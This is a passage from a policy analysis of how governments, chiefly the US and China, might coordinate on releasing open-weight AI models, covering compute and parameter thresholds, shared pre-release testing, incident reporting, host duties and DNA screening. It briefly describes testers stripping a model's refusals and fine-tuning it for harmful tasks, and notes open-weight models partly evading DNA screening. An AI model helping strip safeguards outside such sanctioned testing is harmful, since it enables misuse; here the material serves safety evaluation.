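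A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the claim without verifying it, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Even if the claim is true, registration is not the licence that the final catalogue would require, and it does not show that officials tested the models for dangerous abilities.

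So far, the interim rules haven't stopped developers from publishing very large models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after registration began. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the final rules arrive.

### Comparing the thresholds

The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. That is twice the EU's compute threshold but a fifth of China's. Kimi K3 still meets China's criteria because it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

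| Threshold | A Chinese model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Above | Depends on its exact training compute |
| California: more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Below | Below |
| China: at least 10²⁶ FLOP | Below | Below |
| China: at least 2 trillion parameters | Depends on its size | Above |

A model can be very large without needing an enormous amount of training compute. Kimi K3 and many other large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. A common rule of thumb is:

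training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. These numbers are invented, apart from the model's total size:

6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the same model used all its parameters for every token, it would need 28 times as much compute, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. China's parameter threshold therefore covers large models that its compute threshold would not cover. But a developer could stay below the parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

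None of these thresholds measures dangerous capability. GLM-5.3 is below both of China's numerical thresholds, yet it was the best open-weight model at hacking in Epoch AI's October comparison. Specialised biological models can be even smaller. Evo 2 was trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than any compute threshold in the table. Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Trump revoked the order.

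Compute is still a practical way to decide which models need testing, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU uses it roughly this way. Crossing the compute threshold leads to an evaluation, and the Commission can add models below it. China's top-ten condition comes closer to measuring ability, but it also counts popularity and efficiency, and a model could drop out of the top ten as competitors improved without becoming any less dangerous.

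## What governments could agree on across borders

A country that stops its own developers from publishing dangerous weights gets little protection if developers elsewhere publish similar ones. People can download models published in any country, and nobody can recall the copies. Even if the United States barred its companies from releasing a certain kind of model, someone could still use one from China or France to attack American hospitals.

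Suppose that ten developers could build such a model and that each has a 90% chance of keeping the weights private. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Now suppose that eight of them join an agreement that raises their chance to 99%, while the two outside it are as likely to publish as not:

0.99⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 23%

These numbers are invented, but they show that an agreement can fail most of the time even if its members almost always keep to it. Such an agreement might still delay the first release. For now, American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so a deal between their governments would cover most of the developers that matter. That may change as training gets cheaper.

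### Why rival governments share an interest

Anyone who downloads a Chinese or American model can use it to attack the country it came from. A virus made with a model's help could also spread to that country.

Some Chinese developers acknowledge the risks of open-weight models. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said that publishing models could make AI's safety problems larger and that the company was looking into limiting some of its models' abilities. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, said published models can't be recalled and have no outside protection, but he doubted that restricting models would solve the problem, according to 光明网's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026).

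*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls managing the misuse of open-weight models "a shared international interest", because the risks spread across borders and can't be reversed. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. Its priorities include testing models after harmful retraining and finding ways to trace where a harmful model came from. It describes itself as "not a policy document", and no government has promised to follow any of its recommendations. It complements the International AI Safety Report 2026, which gives governments a common account of the evidence but doesn't commit them to act on it either.

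Governments have a stronger shared interest in preventing some harms than others. All have reason to prevent a pandemic, because none could be sure of keeping it out of its territory. But a government may be content for hackers to use a permissive model for espionage as long as they attack its rivals. CrowdStrike links the hacking group Vapor Panda, which mainly used DeepSeek to run its attacks, to the Chinese government.

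### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level near San Francisco in 2023. When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in further talks revived in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

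In September, the United States and China held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

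US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list this topic. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested the November talks could define a "major risk" and settle which incidents governments must report, and how quickly.

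It is unclear whether those talks took place. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the 27th as the date. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of any meeting.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the summit includes that agreement. Press accounts of the meeting don't mention open weights. Bessent came closest afterwards, when he said that American companies' technological lead was the best defence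 against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). Any serious answer would have to cover open-weight models, because developers lose control of the weights once they release them.

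### Shared tests before release

Under a testing agreement, a developer would give a government institute secure access to a model's weights some weeks before publishing them. The institute would remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, retrain it to perform harmful tasks, run an agreed set of tests and send the results to its counterparts abroad.

Britain and the United States have already assessed an open-weight model together, Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish the weights. But those results don't cover harmful fine-tuning, and four days would have left little time to act on a bad result.

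Governments could check compliance more easily than they can with most weapons agreements. A developer can't publish weights secretly, and anyone who downloads them can repeat the tests. The testing institute could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it examined, so others could confirm that the developer had published the same file. But governments would usually discover a violation after the weights were out, when they could only penalise the developer.

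The tests can be dangerous to share. A good biology test may contain expert advice on a difficult laboratory step, and a realistic cyber test may include a working attack on software that many people haven't updated. Developers could also train on the questions. Institutes could share only the harmless tests and exchange scores from the sensitive ones, but each side would then have to trust scores it couldn't reproduce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with technical information that isn't sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This would be a modest start, but the two sides could at least find out whether they get similar results on the same model.

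At Wuzhen, John Higgins, who heads an international association for AI governance, proposed common tests and cross-border certification. Developers would not have to repeat the certification process in every country, but one careless institute could approve a model for all of them.

### Common capability thresholds

Testing a model won't prevent its release unless governments agree on which results are unacceptable. Existing laws mostly rely on training compute, which is a poor measure of danger. Governments could instead base a common threshold on whether a model can complete a specific task, such as a simulated network attack, after harmful fine-tuning. They would also need to agree on how many attempts testers must make and how much they may spend.

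These details can decide the outcome. Suppose a model completes the attack 10% of the time, and the rule says that one completion in ten attempts is enough to block publication. An institute that follows the rule has a 65% chance of seeing a completion. If two institutes test the model separately, the chance that they reach opposite verdicts is:

2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 45%

With 50 attempts each, they would disagree only about 1% of the time. At the hosting prices for Kimi K3 given earlier, 50 attempts would cost at most $75,000, which a government can easily afford. But more attempts would also make the rule much stricter, since even a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 40% chance of failing the test. Governments would therefore have to agree on an acceptable success rate first and then choose enough attempts to measure it.

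Each government would also be tempted to argue for a threshold just above what its own companies had already published. Thresholds for biology would cause more disagreement than those for hacking, because researchers still don't know how accurately written tests predict success in a laboratory.

### Advance notice to defenders

Before publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws, a developer could use it to search important software and warn the companies that maintain that software about any flaws. Z.AI gave warnings of this kind before it released GLM-5.3. An agreement could set a minimum notice period, and the software companies could confirm that they had received the reports.

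Governments are less safe recipients because an intelligence service that learns of an unfixed flaw may want to exploit it, particularly if a rival uses the affected software. Developers could reduce this danger by sending the technical details only to the software's maintainers, and telling governments when a capable model is coming and what kinds of systems it threatens.

Advance notice of a release is useful only if someone has time to act on it. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A short notice period could therefore leave that software's maintainers with many flaws still unfixed on the day of release.

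### Incident reporting

The planned US–China channel would let each government warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into systems in either country. Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident.

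Mandatory reporting has some support in China. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

The design suits closed models better than open ones, because developers have no logs from private copies of their models. When someone attacks a bank with an open-weight model, the bank, its security company or a business hosting the model will usually find out first, so reporting duties would have to cover them too. The victims may also be outside the US and China, as some of Vapor Panda's were, and a channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't automatically warn them.

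Compliance with a reporting agreement would be hard to check, because a government that stayed silent could say it hadn't known about an incident. It would also have a strong incentive not to report what its own spies did. Reports by private security companies would be a partial check, since they sometimes reveal what a government left out. Even an incomplete system could prevent misunderstandings, though, by letting one government tell another that an accident wasn't a deliberate attack.

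### Duties on model libraries and computing providers

Governments could agree to require public model libraries such as Hugging Face to host the most capable models only if the developer has completed the agreed tests, and to remove altered copies that no longer refuse dangerous requests. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at the site. But a determined group could still find these models elsewhere, and the libraries would struggle to recognise altered copies, because people can rename a model or combine it with others.

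Governments could require companies that run models for customers to verify those who use the most capable models, look for signs of an attack, keep records for a limited time and report serious cases. Companies could do this because every request passes through their machines. Regulators could open test accounts to check whether a company complied.

A requirement for hosts to keep customer records should apply only to models above an agreed capability threshold, because some honest customers choose a host that keeps none. An attacker could still move to a host in a country without this requirement, so the agreement's effectiveness depends on how many countries join.

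Cloud companies that rent out bare machines see much less of what their customers do. A rule based on the number of chips, like the American one on foreign data centres, would have to start at about a dozen chips to cover someone running Kimi K3. It would then apply to a huge number of ordinary customers, and governments would learn little about most of them. Duties on providers would not affect a model that runs on a desktop computer, so these measures will become less useful as small models improve.

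### What each side would have to give up

China would have to accept limits on publishing weights, a policy that has made its models popular around the world. In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", although he warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China (2026). Beijing would need few new procedures to restrict publication, since it has already proposed export licences for leading models, but it would have to replace the automatic approval of published weights with a review.

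The United States would have to apply the same limits to its own companies while encouraging them to publish more. It would also have to show China some test results for American models. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He might find parallel commitments easier to accept than a treaty with an international regulator. Under parallel commitments, each country would enforce its own rules and tell the other what those rules require.

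If two governments agreed to limit the publication of AI models that can be used for hacking, both could keep their hacking tools and train such models in secret for their intelligence services. That makes a limit on publication easier to negotiate than a ban on development. Both would still lose some cover that their intelligence services may value, because investigators have more trouble telling spies from criminals when both use the same public model. Poorer governments that depend on other countries' published models would lose more.

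Many Chinese developers and officials suspect that American safety rules are meant to protect American companies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Gong raised a related objection to calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, saying that progress should follow scientific evidence and market conditions instead of the wishes of powerful people with interests at stake. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) contrasted the US order removing DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies with Microsoft's offering a DeepSeek model to its customers.

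These suspicions don't reduce the risk, but governments should account for them when writing the rules. An agreement would be more credible if it set its thresholds before anyone saw the test scores, and if testers treated Amazon's Ergo exactly like Kimi K3.1 Pro. It should also not restrict weaker models, because doing so would hurt competitors without preventing much harm.

Export controls are another source of distrust. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's foreign ministry later warned against a "technological iron curtain", Gulf News reported in *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The United States could offer to ease the restrictions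 in return for limits on releases. This would be risky because Chinese companies could use the extra chips to train stronger models sooner, and China could later abandon the limits.

Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, a dispute over chips or minerals could also interrupt safety discussions. Technical institutes could do some of the work separately, and Triolo suggests their staff might run the incident channel. China says the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Poorer countries would have more say there, but an agreement among so many governments would probably take years. The few countries with leading developers could start with rules for their own companies and invite others to join.

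### Measures that work even if releases continue

Governments can also make attacks harder to carry out, whichever model the attacker uses, and they can start without a rival's agreement. The Singapore Consensus now gives these defenses more weight than it did in its 2025 edition, because growing misuse has shown that prevention alone isn't enough.

Faster patching is the most broadly useful measure against hacking, though it doesn't help against stolen passwords. Governments could set deadlines for fixing serious software flaws in critical infrastructure and pay for updates at hospitals and local authorities that can't afford them. Inspectors could check compliance by scanning for outdated software.

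American companies now choose which defenders get early access to their strongest closed models, and governments could agree to extend that access to hospitals and power companies in other countries. To limit the added risk of misuse and distillation, a company could scan a customer's systems itself and send back a list of repairs, without giving the customer direct access to the model. Some organisations would refuse to let a foreign company examine their networks, and governments would probably share their doubts.

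To reduce biological risks, governments could require every company that sells custom-made DNA to screen both the sequence and the customer. They could also bar laboratories from buying from suppliers that don't. Inspectors could place test orders to check compliance. As with open weights, a single permissive supplier can serve customers in many countries. But a supplier has to make and ship each order, so a government that discovers a mistake can stop the next order.

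DNA screening does not address chemical weapons, and a state can avoid it by making its own DNA. The screening methods also need regular testing, because open-weight models had some success at getting past them in ABC-Bench.

Governments also need to be able to investigate people who misuse a model privately. RUSI has proposed that Britain clarify its investigatory powers so that the police have the guidance, skills and contacts they will need. When a suspect uses a closed model, the police can ask its developer for account records. If the suspect uses a hosted open-weight model, they can ask the hosting company for any records it keeps. If the suspect runs a private copy, they may have to seize the suspect's computer or get legal authority to access it remotely.

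Clearer powers would help the police act against a suspect in Britain whom they have already identified. They wouldn't help the police find out who is running a model in private, and a British warrant has little force against a hacker in a country that won't cooperate. The law would also have to protect ordinary users, since having an open-weight model on a computer is not evidence of a crime.

| Measure | Harm it could reduce | Main gap | If another country publishes a dangerous model |
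|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on release | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Models already public; states with their own models | Loses most of its effect |
| Faster patching | Attacks through known software flaws | Stolen passwords; equipment that nobody can update | Still works |
| Early access for defenders | Attacks through flaws that defenders find first | Organisations without access or staff to make repairs | Flaws already fixed stay fixed |
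| DNA screening | Biological attacks that need ordered DNA | Permissive suppliers; state programmes | Still works, if it can detect new designs |
| Lawful investigation | Misuse by suspects within reach of the police | Unknown users; hackers protected by a state | Still works |

Limits on release would cover more kinds of misuse than any other measure in the table, possibly including some that nobody has thought of yet. They would also be the hardest to agree on and the easiest for one developer to undermine. Patching and DNA screening cover less, but each country that adopts them gains something even if others refuse. Both measures would make limits on release more useful, because a delay of a few months helps only if defenders use it to close the gaps a new model could exploit.
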